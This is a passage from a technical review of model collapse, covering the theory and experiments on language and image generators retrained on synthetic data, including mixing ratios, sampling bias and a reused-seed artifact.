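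With unlimited samples, the model that best fits the real data is a fixed point of this loop. It has the highest likelihood on the real data by definition, and no other model can fit its own samples better than it does. The harder question is whether the loop is stable, meaning that a slightly inaccurate model moves back toward this point. Bertrand and colleagues prove that it does if

λ × (1 + Lε/a) < 1/2

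ε is the Wasserstein distance between the best available model and the real distribution. L measures how much the curvature of the log-likelihood varies between examples, and a measures how sharply the likelihood falls as the parameters move away from their best values. Even with a perfect model family, where ε is zero, λ has to be below 1/2, which means fewer than one synthetic example for every two real ones, or less than one third of the training data.

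This limit came from the method of proof. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, which mainly concerns curated data, also proves stability without curation whenever Lε < a and

λ < a/(2Lε)

A better-fitting model family allows a larger share of synthetic data. If Lε/a is 0.1, synthetic data can make up as much as 83 percent of the training set, and if it is 0.01, as much as 98 percent. With a perfect family, the share can be anything below 100 percent. The error is then multiplied by the synthetic share each generation, so with 90 percent synthetic data, about 35 percent of the initial error remains after ten generations.

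These two conditions assume unlimited samples and a first model already close to the best one. Bertrand and colleagues show that with finite samples, later models still stay near the best model with high probability, assuming limits on the statistical and optimisation errors. *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Self-Consuming Generative Models* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) avoids that assumption by analysing a simplified diffusion model in detail.

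Their bound has a simple structure. If the real share is r, then at most a fraction 1 − r of the previous generation's error passes to the next one. Each generation adds about the same amount of new error, so the total is at most

1 + (1 − r) + (1 − r)² + … = 1/r

times the error of one round. This gives a factor of 2 for a real share of 50 percent, 10 for 10 percent and 100 for 1 percent. As r approaches zero, the total grows in proportion to the number of generations, as it does under replace.

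If the loop runs on purely synthetic data and real data are added only at the end, the synthetic data already contain the error from all the earlier rounds. To keep the final error at the level of a single round, the share of synthetic data in the last training set has to fall roughly in inverse proportion to the number of generations.

Fu and colleagues also examine adding more synthetic data while the amount of real data stays fixed. The extra examples reduce the sampling error in each round but dilute the real data, so the upper bound on error rises at first and later falls. For ten mixed generations, the bound peaks at about four times its starting value, with around 18 synthetic examples per real one, and returns to the starting value only at about 14,600. The actual error could be much smaller than the bound, but the formula gives little reason to expect a modest increase in synthetic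 data to help.

*A Theoretical Perspective* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) obtains the same 1/r factor for more general models. The proof requires "recursive stability", meaning that changing one example in the original data has only a small effect on the outputs many generations later. The paper also proves that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, have this property in a setting where the model learns from examples in its input.

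### Exact errors with fresh real data

Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, calculate the exact expected error for a simple language model, where the other analyses give only upper bounds. The model estimates the probability of each possible next word in a given context. Each training example is a fresh real one with probability r, and otherwise comes from the latest model. If every generation uses n examples, the expected squared error R follows

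Rₜ = R₀ + (1 − 1/n) × (1 − r)² × Rₜ₋₁

and settles at

R₀ / [1 − (1 − 1/n) × (1 − r)²]

For large n, the final squared error is 1.33 times the first model's when 50 percent of the data are real, 5.3 times when 10 percent are, and about 50 times when 1 percent are. With no real data, it is n times the first model's. With an average of one real example per generation, it is about n/3 times, which is consistent with the earlier result for one outside data point.

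A loop with a fixed sample size would need about 37 percent fresh real data every generation to match the limit of 1.64 under accumulation. Accumulation uses no new real data, but its training set keeps growing.

Fresh real data can make later models better than the first one, which accumulation cannot do. Bakshi and Chakraborty prove that if the real share stays constant and the sample size grows without limit, the error goes to zero. The error can also go to zero when the real share declines, for example as 1/t while the sample size grows as t², so the number of real examples per generation still increases.

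Accumulation alone can't do this in their model, and they give a more general reason. Synthetic data from an earlier model contain no information about the real distribution beyond what was in the original data. For any later model, some method of processing the original data therefore gives an expected loss at least as low, provided the loss is convex and the process that generated the synthetic data is known. This method may be quite different from the one the developers used, so synthetic data can still improve a model if the original training was inefficient.

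Bakshi and Chakraborty use "collapse" for any loop that ends with a larger error than the first model had. By that definition, accumulation leads to collapse, although Gerstgrasser and colleagues say it avoids collapse because its error stays bounded.

### A persistent offset

The proofs for accumulation and the exact calculation for constant shares both assume that the new error in each generation averages zero. Random errors partly cancel, whereas the general bound allows for errors that all point in the same direction. At a real share of 10 percent, the squared error is 5.3 times the original, so the typical error is 2.3 times the original, far below the factor of 10 in the general bound.

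The following example, which is constructed and not a published result, illustrates the difference. Suppose each model estimates a mean, and the first model gets it exactly right. Samples are unlimited, so there is no random error. But every time a model generates data, the values are too high by b, perhaps because of a biased sampler or a filter that favours high values.

Under replace, every fit after the first adds b to the error, which reaches 99b after 100 fits. Under accumulate, the newest batch is only one part in n of the data, so the nth fit adds b/n. The error after 100 fits is

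b × (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100) ≈ 4.2b

When data accumulate, random errors stay bounded because the variance added by the nth fit shrinks as 1/n². If every fit also has the same offset b, its contribution shrinks only as 1/n, and the sum of those terms has no limit. The resulting error reaches about 6.5b after 1,000 fits and continues to grow.

With a constant real share r, each generation's error is (1 − r) times the sum of the previous generation's error and b. The error stops changing when it equals b × (1 − r)/r, which is 9b for a real share of 10 percent and b for 50 percent.

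| Loop | Squared random error after 100 fits, relative to the first model | Error from the offset after 100 fits |
|---|---|---|
| Replace | 100 | 99b |
| Growing set of purely synthetic data | 5.2 | 99b |
| Accumulate | 1.6 | 4.2b, still growing |
| 10% fresh real data | 5.3 | 9b, settled |
| 50% fresh real data | 1.3 | b, settled |

Accumulation therefore bounds random error but not the error from a persistent offset in one direction. A growing set of purely synthetic data greatly reduces random error but gives no protection against the offset. Over a practical number of generations, accumulation can still do better than keeping a small constant share of real data. Its error from the offset would take about 12,000 generations to exceed 9b, the limit for the loop with 10 percent real data, but it exceeds the limit for the 50 percent loop at the fourth fit.

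A bias in practice need not add the same amount every time. The sampler described earlier, for example, keeps only 80 percent of the variance. Under accumulate, the variance falls to 43 percent of the original after 100 fits and 17 percent after 10,000, and continues toward zero. With a constant real share of 10 percent, it settles at 36 percent.

The designs also respond differently to a one-time error. Suppose one generation's synthetic data are offset by b and all other generations sample faithfully. Under replace, every later model is off by b. Under accumulate, the error shifts the mean by b/2 if it comes in the first synthetic batch and by b/10 if it enters the data at the tenth fit, and later models keep this shift. With a real share of 10 percent, the next model is off by 0.9b, but the error falls to about 0.11b after another 20 generations.

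In this example, once the offset stops, the mean stays where it is under replace or accumulate, because each model reproduces the average it learned. Keeping the original data makes the mean harder to shift but doesn't bring it back. If a constant share of the training data is real, the mean can settle only at the real mean. An earlier model's outputs could therefore have a lasting effect on later models in the first two designs, provided that the learners copy what they receive. Whether neural networks copy a trait this faithfully has to be tested separately.

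### How a tiny synthetic share can limit larger datasets

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Model Collapse*, appear to contradict the results on accumulation. They report that as little as one synthetic example per 1,000 can stop larger training sets from improving a model. (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), the first version of the paper, gave a figure of 1 percent.)

Their main theorem concerns a single round of linear regression. Real examples follow one set of weights, and synthetic examples follow another. The average squared difference between the two sets of predictions is c², and it stays the same however large the dataset becomes. If the synthetic share is s, the model learns weights that lie a fraction s of the way from the real ones to the synthetic ones. Its squared error is therefore about

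σ²d/n + s²c²

where n is the total number of examples, d is the number of weights and σ² is the noise variance. More data reduce the first term but leave the second unchanged, so the error reaches a floor. The only way to remove the floor is to reduce the synthetic share toward zero. Weighting the two kinds of data differently doesn't solve the problem, because the best weight for the synthetic data approaches zero as the dataset grows.

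The formula also shows that the effect can be small. With one synthetic example per 1,000, s² is one millionth. If c² equals the noise variance, the floor is as large as the ordinary sampling error only when there are a million examples per weight. At a synthetic share of 50 percent, this happens at four examples per weight. The result for tiny shares therefore describes the limit of very large datasets, and a small amount of synthetic data need not cause noticeable damage in smaller ones.

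Barzilai and Shamir point out that the synthetic data in *Strong Model Collapse* come from a fixed "bad" distribution rather than from a loop in which each model learns from earlier ones, as in accumulation. In the accumulation proofs, synthetic data differ from real data because earlier models were trained on finite samples. More data per generation make those models more accurate, so c² shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Both terms of the formula therefore fall as n grows, and the error has no floor.

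The two sides also define collapse differently. Dohmatob and colleagues mean that the error stops falling as the training set grows, whereas Gerstgrasser and colleagues mean that the error grows without limit. In the offset example with a 50 percent real share, the error never exceeds b, but no increase in sample size can bring the eventual error below b. The example therefore counts as collapse under Dohmatob's definition but not under Gerstgrasser's.

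Whether accumulation is enough therefore depends partly on why a model's outputs differ from real data. If they differ only because samples are finite, accumulation limits the error in well-behaved models, and larger batches reduce it. If the error comes from a sampler, a filter or a flaw in the learner, more data may not help, and the error can build up over generations even when all the original data are kept.

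Dohmatob and colleagues tested their predictions on neural networks, again for a single round of mixing. On handwritten digits, a larger synthetic share slowed the improvement from extra data and eventually stopped it. In that experiment, another network produced the synthetic labels, and the experimenters added noise to them.

Dohmatob and colleagues also trained small GPT-2 language models on children's stories. The original stories were generated by Mixtral, another language model, and the synthetic ones by a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters. With even moderate amounts of synthetic text, test loss fell more slowly as the training set grew. They expected the loss to eventually level off or improve much more slowly, but the experiment did not establish a floor like the one in their theorem.

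## Retraining experiments with language models

The error bounds for accumulated and mixed data assume that each model supplies fresh, independent samples and that the next model learns from them almost perfectly. Experiments with language models usually break at least one of these assumptions. Most of the experiments find a loss of quality or variety when each generation's data replaces the earlier data, but the loss often comes too quickly to be random drift.

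### Continuing Wikipedia passages

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with 125 million parameters, on the Wikipedia articles in WikiText-2. They split the text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. The continuations, which matched the original dataset in size, became the next model's training data. Each round of fine-tuning began from a pretrained model. They ran every experiment five times and showed outputs up to generation 9.

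In the first version, the models trained for five epochs, or passes through the data, and no original text stayed in the training set. Perplexity on real test text rose from about 20 to 28, a rise of 0.34 in cross-entropy. The later models still did far better than the pretrained model without fine-tuning, which scored 115. The article also gives 34 as the mean perplexity after fine-tuning on real text, which is hard to reconcile with a starting point of 20. In the second version, every new training set included a random tenth of the original data, and performance fell only slightly. But this version used ten epochs instead of five, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the real data.

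Even the first version was not a pure replace loop, because the prompts always came from the original WikiText-2 blocks, which tied the topics to real text. The continuations were generated by five-way beam search rather than random sampling. This method keeps the five most probable partial continuations at each step and finally returns the best one. It favours probable text in every generation, which causes a directed shift on top of any sampling error, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

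Shumailov and colleagues also scored the outputs with the first model. Over the generations, more of the outputs had low perplexity, but a long tail of passages also appeared that the first model would almost never have produced. The later models were losing rare cases from the original data and adding errors of their own. In one example, given a prompt about medieval church towers, generation 0 continued with a muddled passage on church architecture, generation 5 with a list of languages, and generation 9 with a list of jackrabbits in various colours.

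Many outputs repeated phrases, so the team tested whether repetition caused the decline. They added a strong penalty for repeating tokens, which pushed the models toward less probable continuations. Later models did even worse, with perplexity about double the original.

### Children's stories under replace and accumulate

Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained every model from scratch and sampled the synthetic data at random instead of using beam search. Their original data were TinyStories, about 470 million tokens of stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at a kindergarten reading level, so even the "real" data were machine-generated. The experiment can still show how well repeated retraining preserves the starting distribution, but that distribution probably has fewer rare cases than human writing.

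They used a small GPT-2 model and three Llama-2 models, usually with one epoch of training and a sampling temperature of 1. Each generation produced as much text as the original dataset. The test losses were as follows:

| Model and setting | First model | Fourth, accumulate | Fourth, growing synthetic set | Fourth, replace | Tenth, replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.18 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
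| Same, temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | – | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Same, temperature 1, a fifth of the data | 2.56 | 2.28 | 2.91 | 3.21 | 3.72 |
| Same fifth, three epochs | 1.99 | 1.87 | – | 2.62 | – |
| Llama-2, 12 million | 2.06 | 1.94 | – | 2.72 | – |
| Llama-2, 42 million | 1.90 | 1.76 | – | 2.52 | – |
| Llama-2, 126 million | 1.71 | 1.59 | – | 2.23 | – |

Loss rose under replace and fell slightly under accumulate in every setting. By the eighth generation under replace, the largest model wrote invented words such as "possibilitant", while its stories under accumulate still read normally in the third generation.

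Even when the synthetic dataset grew to match the size of the accumulated dataset, the loss still rose by 0.36, so larger datasets explain only part of the advantage of accumulating data.

Temperature had a much larger effect. At 0.3, the sampler turns probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 into 0.99 and 0.01. At this temperature, the tenth model under replace had a loss of 9.85 on real text, equivalent to choosing among 19,000 equally likely tokens. Under accumulate, the same temperature had done almost no harm by the fourth generation.

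The improvement under accumulate does not show that the synthetic stories contained new information, because the first model had not trained for long enough and almost any extra training on similar text would probably have helped. With a fifth of the data, adding three synthetic batches lowered the loss from 2.56 to 2.28, but three passes through the original fifth alone lowered it to 1.99.

### How much of the rise is sampling error

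The formulas for sampling error allow a rough check on why loss rose when each new synthetic set replaced the last. If the first model's error is one unit, sampling error should add three units by the fourth fit with replacement, but only 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4, or 1.08 units, with a growing synthetic set. The growing set should therefore avoid 64 percent of the added loss. In the 9-million-parameter model, it avoided 38 percent.

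The effect of dataset size is further from the prediction. Sampling error should be about five times larger with a fifth of the data, but by the fourth generation the loss had risen by 0.65 with the smaller dataset and 0.58 with the full one. The formulas describe small errors in well-behaved models, so an exact match would be surprising. But the gap between the predicted and measured effects is large enough to suggest that most of the rise came from imperfect learning in each generation, which more samples alone would not fix.

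Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained GeoDiff, a diffusion model that generates the three-dimensional shapes of molecules, on 40,000 shapes of drug-like molecules and ran the retraining loop for eight generations. When synthetic data replaced the earlier data, the loss jumped in the first round and then changed little, which also looks unlike a steady build-up of sampling noise. When synthetic data was added to the earlier data, the loss stayed roughly constant.

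### What test loss can miss

A low test loss does not guarantee that a model's outputs resemble the original data. Suppose a model learns its training mixture perfectly, and a fraction r of the passages in that mixture are real. It then gives every real passage at least r times its original probability. For a passage of L tokens, the loss per token can rise by at most

ln(1/r) / L

With a real share of 10 percent and passages of 64 tokens, the limit is 0.036, which would raise a perplexity of 20 to only about 20.7. This holds whatever the other 90 percent of the model's outputs are, even copies of a single sentence. The calculation is idealized, since real networks do not learn mixtures perfectly. But it shows why Shumailov and colleagues could see only minor degradation with a tenth of the original data, and why accumulating data worked so well at a temperature of 0.3, even if the models'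 outputs had changed considerably.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiment with faces shows a difference between what a model can represent and what it generates. They trained variational autoencoders on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. These networks learn to compress each image into a short code and rebuild it from that code, and they generate new images from random codes. Each generation trained for 100 epochs and then produced 163,000 new faces.

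Under replace, the models eventually generated a single type of face. Under accumulate, the faces still varied in major features such as gender, but details like glasses and accessories no longer seemed to appear. The same network could still reconstruct test photographs of people with glasses and hats, so it could represent these rare features, but it rarely generated them, and the next generation is trained on what a model generates. The test loss also rose slowly under accumulate, unlike in the text experiments.

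The minor degradation with 10 percent real data is therefore weak evidence that such a share preserves the whole distribution. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that small, fixed proportions of real data are not enough to stop collapse. According to its geometric analysis, the effective amount of human data needed is higher than earlier work implied.

### Larger models and fixed-size training sets

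Kazdan and colleagues repeated the comparison with Google's Gemma 2 models at 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on HelpSteer2, an instruction-following dataset from Nvidia, and trained ten models in each lineage. At all three sizes, test loss rose when each generation's synthetic data replaced the earlier data and stayed stable when it was added to the earlier data.

The accumulate-and-subsample method, which keeps the training set at a fixed size, gave losses between those of the other two methods. The same order appeared in small models pretrained on TinyStories and in three simpler settings, including linear regression. Its loss usually levelled off, but at a higher value than with the accumulate method. This fits the earlier calculation for a simple average, where using a fixed-size sample raised the upper limit on error but did not remove it.

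In a separate experiment, the researchers tested when synthetic data help. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on HelpSteer2, generated 100,000 answers with it, and discarded those longer than 512 tokens, which left 55,000. Then they trained new models on different combinations of real and synthetic examples. With 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding a small amount of synthetic data lowered the test loss, and about 1,024 synthetic examples worked best. With more real examples, adding synthetic data almost always raised the loss. Removing all the synthetic data sometimes lowered the loss more than doubling the real data would have.

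Both the number of real examples and their share of the dataset affected the loss. The number alone explained 59 percent of the variation in loss, and the share alone explained 34 percent. This experiment covers only one round. The model that wrote the synthetic answers had learned from HelpSteer2, so its answers may have helped because they contained information from real examples that were missing from the small training sets. A loop that starts with only 1,000 real examples would not have this advantage.

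### When the random numbers repeat

Duplicated text complicates Kazdan and colleagues' results. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) audited their code and released data and found that the sampling script sent 64 identical empty prompts at a time, all with the same random seed. A seed is the number that starts a random number generator, so the same seed produces the same sequence. When Liu and Han ran such a call, it returned 64 different texts, each copied 64 times.

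The released data for the 27-billion-parameter model show a similar pattern. In one run, three-quarters of the rows in the second iteration were texts that occurred between 54 and 60 times. If that dataset had 12,500 rows, the repeated rows would contain only about 165 different texts. The effective number of samples was therefore much smaller than the number of rows, so the theory predicts much larger sampling errors. The audit does not establish how much this repetition affected the published losses.

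Liu and Han also showed that repeated random numbers can cause very fast collapse when the prompts differ. They retrained models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on continuations of Wikipedia passages, generated at a temperature of 1. In each generation, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on 2,100 continuations that had passed a quality filter, with no real passages in the training set.

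They generated text with vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. To choose a token, vLLM draws a random number q for every token in the vocabulary and picks the one with the largest p/q, where p is the token's probability. If the draws are independent, this selects each token with probability p. But if every request in a batch uses the same seed, a token with a very small q at, say, the twentieth step is likely to be chosen at that step in many unrelated passages. Fine-tuning then raises the probability of the chosen tokens. If the next generation uses the same seed, the same tokens get small q values again and are chosen even more often.

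Liu and Han separated the two conditions by changing the seeds. The table shows what fraction of the four-word sequences in the third generation's text were unique. This fraction was about 0.98 or higher at the start.

| Seeds | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
|---|---|---|
| One for the whole batch, same in every generation | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| One for the whole batch, new in every generation | 0.96 | 0.98 |
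| One per passage, same in every generation | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One per passage, new in every generation | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Diversity fell quickly only when all the passages in a batch shared the same random numbers and every generation reused them. A single phrase then eventually appeared in every StableLM-2-1.6B passage. When Liu and Han gave the third-generation model a separate seed for each passage, the phrase still appeared in 46 percent of its outputs, so the model had learned it.

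Chance selected the phrase once, and the repeated seed then favoured it in every generation. Neither random drift nor the content of the original data was the cause. Someone who saw only the outputs might suspect that an earlier model was promoting the phrase, although nobody had chosen it. Liu and Han did not check which other published collapses might have the same cause. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, for example, also used vLLM, but that does not mean they reused a seed.

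With independent seeds, five of the eight models changed slowly. After three generations, the perplexity of their outputs, as measured by GPT-2, was about 1.3 to 2 times its initial value. The other three models became incoherent. Granite-3.3-2B, for example, produced long runs of symbols in 93 percent of its samples, yet almost all its four-word sequences were unique, which shows that gibberish can score almost perfectly on a measure of diversity.

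### Correct expressions with less variety

It's hard to tell from ordinary text whether quality and variety are changing in opposite directions. *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* solves this problem with logical expressions such as "not (True and False)", which a computer can check. A network with 10.6 million parameters learned from 10,000 different true expressions. Each new model was trained from scratch, and the loop ran for 50 generations at a sampling temperature of 0.8.

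Almost all the outputs followed the grammar. About a fifth of the first model's expressions were false, but false ones then became rarer, and under replace they had disappeared by generation 6. The outputs also grew more similar, as measured by the average number of token changes needed to turn one into another. Counting distinct expressions would have missed the early part of this decline in variety, because the count held steady until about generation 10. It then dropped to roughly 400 by generation 15 and to one by generation 39.

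Other ways of assembling the training data slowed the loss of diversity:

| Training data | Fall in diversity after 50 generations |
|---|---|
| Replace | 100% |
| Fixed size, a tenth replaced in each generation | 68% |
| Fixed size, equal parts from the original data and every later batch | 30% |
| Growing, with no new real data | About 36% |
| Growing, with 10% new real data in each batch | 22% |
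| Growing, with 25% new real data in each batch | About 11% |

Random drift cannot explain the result in the replace condition, because with 10,000 independent samples per generation it would remove only about 0.4 percent of diversity in 39 generations. The sampling temperature is a more likely cause. If one token is four times as probable as another, a temperature of 0.8 raises the odds to 5.7 to 1. If a perfect learner copies the output each round, the odds reach about 400,000 to 1 after ten rounds.

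The same effect could account for the rising correctness. When the researchers started with only false expressions, the outputs became entirely false. They also ran five lineages that started with equal numbers of true and false expressions. One quickly became all true, one quickly became all false, one shifted slowly toward true, and two stayed balanced for all ten generations. The loop was probably reinforcing whichever kind was in the majority, with chance determining the direction when the two were equal. An even split may be an unstable fixed point.

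The results also fit the theory of a persistent offset, because accumulating data slowed the loss of diversity without stopping it. The evidence does not support the researchers' expectation that diversity will eventually reach zero in all these loops. When every batch contains new real data, the training set always keeps some of the original variety, so a model that learns it reasonably well cannot end up with a single output. Most settings were run only once, so small differences between them are unreliable.

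### Wrong answers in fluent sentences

Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, asked whether models lose facts before they lose fluency. They used the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 1B, a Google model with a billion parameters, and 8,000 WikiText-2 passages of 64 tokens. In each generation, 25, 50 or 100 percent of the training text was continuations written by the previous model and the rest was real, though one passage in the appendix reverses the synthetic and real shares. The models sampled each token from the 64 most probable candidates, narrowed further to those making up the top 95 percent of total probability. Each generation trained for half an epoch, and the experiment ran for about 15 generations.

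Each model answered 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge benchmark on which random guessing scores 25 percent. With fully synthetic data, accuracy fell in the first few generations, and the text soon broke down as well. By generation 8, one sample was repeating a phrase about neighbouring kingdoms. Accuracy fell around the middle of the run with 50 percent synthetic data, and later with 25 percent synthetic data. With both mixes, the models kept giving well-formed answers after their accuracy had dropped.

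One question was about Spanish motives in the Americas. With 25 percent synthetic data in the training set, the generation 4 model gave the correct answer a probability of about 0.95, while the generation 6 model gave a wrong answer a probability of 0.94. A reader could not have detected the error from the form of the answer or the model's confidence.

The timing of collapse also depended on the prompt format. With 50 percent synthetic training data, accuracy on a US history test collapsed by generation 6 when the prompt included worked examples and around generation 8 when it asked for a short answer.

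In another experiment, Keisha and colleagues trained models on passages chosen for their relevance to world religions and tested the models on the same subject. Accuracy fell by 0.05 percentage points per generation, compared with 0.84 points with general passages. This suggests that relevant training text can help protect accuracy in a narrow field, but the result covers only one subject.

The study lacks an important control, a lineage trained repeatedly on real text alone. Fine-tuning a question-answering model on short encyclopedia passages could damage its answers even without synthetic data. The comparison between shares suggests that more synthetic text speeds up the decline, but it doesn't show how much of the decline the synthetic text causes. The reporting is also inconsistent. Generation 0 is supposed to be the same unmodified model in all three lineages, yet it answers the question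 about Spain differently in the fully synthetic one. The average accuracies in the statistical analysis of prompt formats, from 0.41 to 0.72, are higher than the values in the corresponding graph.

### Model size, generations and starting weights

The largest model in these experiments has 27 billion parameters, but its developers had already pretrained it, and the largest one trained from scratch has 126 million. When synthetic data replaced earlier data, the loss of Gerstgrasser and colleagues' Llama-2 models rose by 0.66 by the fourth generation with 12 million parameters and by 0.53 with 126 million. This small difference is little help in predicting what would happen to a model thousands of times larger, especially one trained on trillions of tokens.

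Most of the loops ran for ten generations or fewer, which may be too short to reveal late changes. In *SIGMA*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026) followed two loops for 50 generations. Both used 1,000 passages of technical documentation and trained on a fixed mixture of real text and new continuations. One loop restarted each generation from the same base model, while the other continued training from the previous generation's weights (the network's learned parameter values).

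To measure variety, they gave each model the same prompts and converted its answers into vectors of 384 numbers. They then calculated a logarithm of the volume that these vectors span. It fell by 151 when the weights restarted and by 1,537 when they carried over. Averaged over the 384 dimensions, the squared spread shrank to about 67 percent of its initial value in the first loop and to 2 percent in the second. The decline in the second loop became much faster around generation 20. (A second, more conservative measure hardly changed in that loop, so the size of the difference depends on the measure.)

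Liu and Han made the same comparison with StableLM-2-1.6B, using independent seeds, and found no such gap. Diversity and perplexity were about the same in both designs at generation 3, and they stayed level through generation 5 in the design that carried weights forward. The two findings need not conflict, because a five-generation run could not show a change that begins at generation 20.

Fine-tuning also makes the real share harder to interpret. A pretrained model's weights retain some information from a large amount of text, most of it probably written by people. When every generation restarts from those weights, it receives information about the original distribution even if its training set is entirely synthetic. The replace theorems don't include this extra source of information, so a slow decline in a fine-tuning loop doesn't show that training from scratch would be equally safe.

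The starting weights also affect whether a trait persists. A trait might fade because each new model starts from the same neutral weights, or persist because the starting weights already favoured it.

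## Retraining experiments with image generators and biased sampling

Several of the language-model loops changed faster than random drift can explain, and the sampling method was a likely cause. The effect of sampling is easier to isolate in image generators, because many of them have a setting that raises quality but reduces variety, and experimenters can adjust it without changing the rest of the loop.

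### Training only on generated images

Alemohammad and colleagues ran their main experiments with StyleGAN2, which they trained on 70,000 photographs of faces from the FFHQ dataset, and a diffusion model, which they trained on the 60,000 handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset. In the fully synthetic loop, each new model trained on as many generated images as the original dataset contained.

The researchers tracked precision, recall and FID, for which a lower score is better. Precision is the share of generated images that lie close to a real one, and recall is the share of real images that lie close to a generated one. With unbiased sampling, FID rose over the generations while precision and recall fell. A cross-hatched pattern appeared on the generated faces and grew stronger with each generation. The diffusion model's digits were illegible by generation 10. Wasserstein GANs, another kind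 of image generator, got worse on all three measures throughout a 100-generation run on MNIST.

Sampling error is an unlikely cause of the cross-hatching, since random errors would not favour the same pattern every time. Alemohammad and colleagues suggest that the pattern may come from StyleGAN2's architecture. If so, each model inherits the flaw and adds a similar one, much like the persistent offset in the earlier calculations.

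A smaller experiment by Bertrand and colleagues also suggests that variance is lost more through how the model learns than through sampling error. They trained a diffusion model on 10,000 points in eight clusters and then retrained it only on its own output. After 100 rounds, almost all the points lay very near the centres of the clusters. With about 1,250 points per cluster, sampling error alone would typically have reduced the variance within a cluster by only about 8 percent.

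All eight clusters survived in that run, so the overall variance would have changed much less than the variance within each cluster. In other cases, whole clusters disappear, as they did over 2,000 generations when Alemohammad and colleagues repeatedly fitted a mixture of bell curves to data with 25 clusters. Overall variance was a poor measure of this loss, and recall was a better one.

### Sampling that favours typical images

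Users of image generators usually prefer a good picture to an unusual one, and the software can favour typical outputs automatically. Alemohammad and colleagues describe this sampling bias with a number, λ, which runs from 1 for unbiased sampling down to 0 for only the most typical outputs. For a bell curve, λ multiplies the variance. In StyleGAN2, it is the "truncation" setting, which pulls the random code behind each image toward the average code. In the diffusion model, it depends on guidance, a setting that pushes each image toward what is characteristic of the requested digit.

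A repeat of the fully synthetic loop used biased sampling, with λ = 0.7 for faces and 0.5 for digits. Precision rose over the generations, but recall fell faster than it had without the bias, and FID still got worse. The digits remained legible, but the later models produced little more than one version of each, and recall dropped to zero. Someone judging these images one at a time would probably think the models were improving.

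Biased sampling does not always protect quality. In *On the Caveats of AI Autophagy*, Xing, Shi and colleagues (2024) ran a similar loop with StyleGAN on pictures of cats, also with a truncation setting of 0.7, and their sample images lost both quality and variety.

### Keeping the original images

Alemohammad and colleagues also tested loops that kept all the real images. In the StyleGAN2 version, every generation added 70,000 synthetic faces to a growing pool, so real images made up one-sixth of the pool by the sixth model. Precision and recall still declined and the cross-hatching still appeared, but more slowly than in the fully synthetic loop. Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the levelling FID curve from this run as evidence against collapse.

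The digit experiments compared two ways of adding synthetic data. One used 60,000 real images and 60,000 from the latest model, a constant real share of 50 percent. The other used the same real images plus the output of every earlier model. With biased sampling, models trained on the growing pool degraded more slowly. In the constructed example of a persistent offset, accumulation instead does worse than a 50 percent real share from the fourth fit onward. But that example assumes that each round adds the same error, and the growing pool gave the models many more images to train on, so the example is a poor guide to how quickly a neural network will change.

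Bertrand and colleagues were more optimistic about keeping a fixed set of real images. They used CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs, and a 64-pixel version of FFHQ. Their generators included EDM, a diffusion model, and OTCFM, a related model that learns a smooth path from random noise to an image. As in their theory, they kept all the real images and started each round of training from the previous model's weights. They ran 20 rounds, each adding at most one synthetic image for every real one.

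Training on synthetic images alone made every model diverge from the real data. With real images included, the results depended on the dataset:

| Model and data | Mixtures that stayed stable |
|---|---|
| EDM on CIFAR-10 | All those tested, up to one synthetic image per real image |
| EDM on FFHQ faces | Fewer than one synthetic image per two real images |

The limit for faces matches the one in Bertrand and colleagues' stability condition for a perfect model family. But the CIFAR-10 result and the later proof both show that a loop can be stable beyond that limit. Even in stable loops, EDM's precision fell over the rounds while its recall rose, and OTCFM's precision on CIFAR-10 rose.

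Bertrand and colleagues write that their theory, unlike Alemohammad and colleagues' experiments, suggests that a loop may be stable without new real data. The two groups' experiments conflict less than this suggests, because their setups differed. Bertrand and colleagues' mixed datasets were always at least half real, and their models started from weights already trained on the real images. Alemohammad and colleagues trained each model from scratch and let the real share of the face data shrink.

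Researchers also differed on what counts as a successful loop. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024), partly by the same researchers as the original three-loop study, distinguishes mitigating the decline, where the error levels off, possibly at a higher level than the first model's, from preventing it, where later models are at least as good as the first. The paper counts Bertrand and colleagues' result as mitigation and adds that nobody had yet achieved prevention in a closed loop without outside knowledge.

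### Adding new real images

Alemohammad and colleagues tested their fresh data loop with a diffusion model that trained on 2,000 real and 2,000 synthetic digits per generation, and with a bell curve in 100 dimensions. The error soon settled at a level that depended on the amounts of real and synthetic data and on the sampling bias, but not on how much data they had used to train the first model.

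The experiments also measured the effective sample size, which is the number of real examples that would give the same accuracy as the retraining loop eventually reached. For the bell curve with unbiased sampling, synthetic data always raised this number because they carried information from real examples in earlier generations. With biased sampling, synthetic data helped only up to a limit, and the acceptable ratio of synthetic to real data shrank as the amount of real data grew.

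A small bias can also stop larger datasets from helping. With 10 percent real data and values of λ between 0.9 and 0.97, the error fell more and more slowly as the dataset grew. The variance formula explains why. If r is the real share, the variance settles at

r / [1 − (1 − r) × λ]

of its true value. For r = 0.1, this is 79 percent at λ = 0.97 and 53 percent at λ = 0.9. The number of samples does not appear in the formula, so extra data cannot restore the missing variance.

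### How fast diffusion models forget old errors

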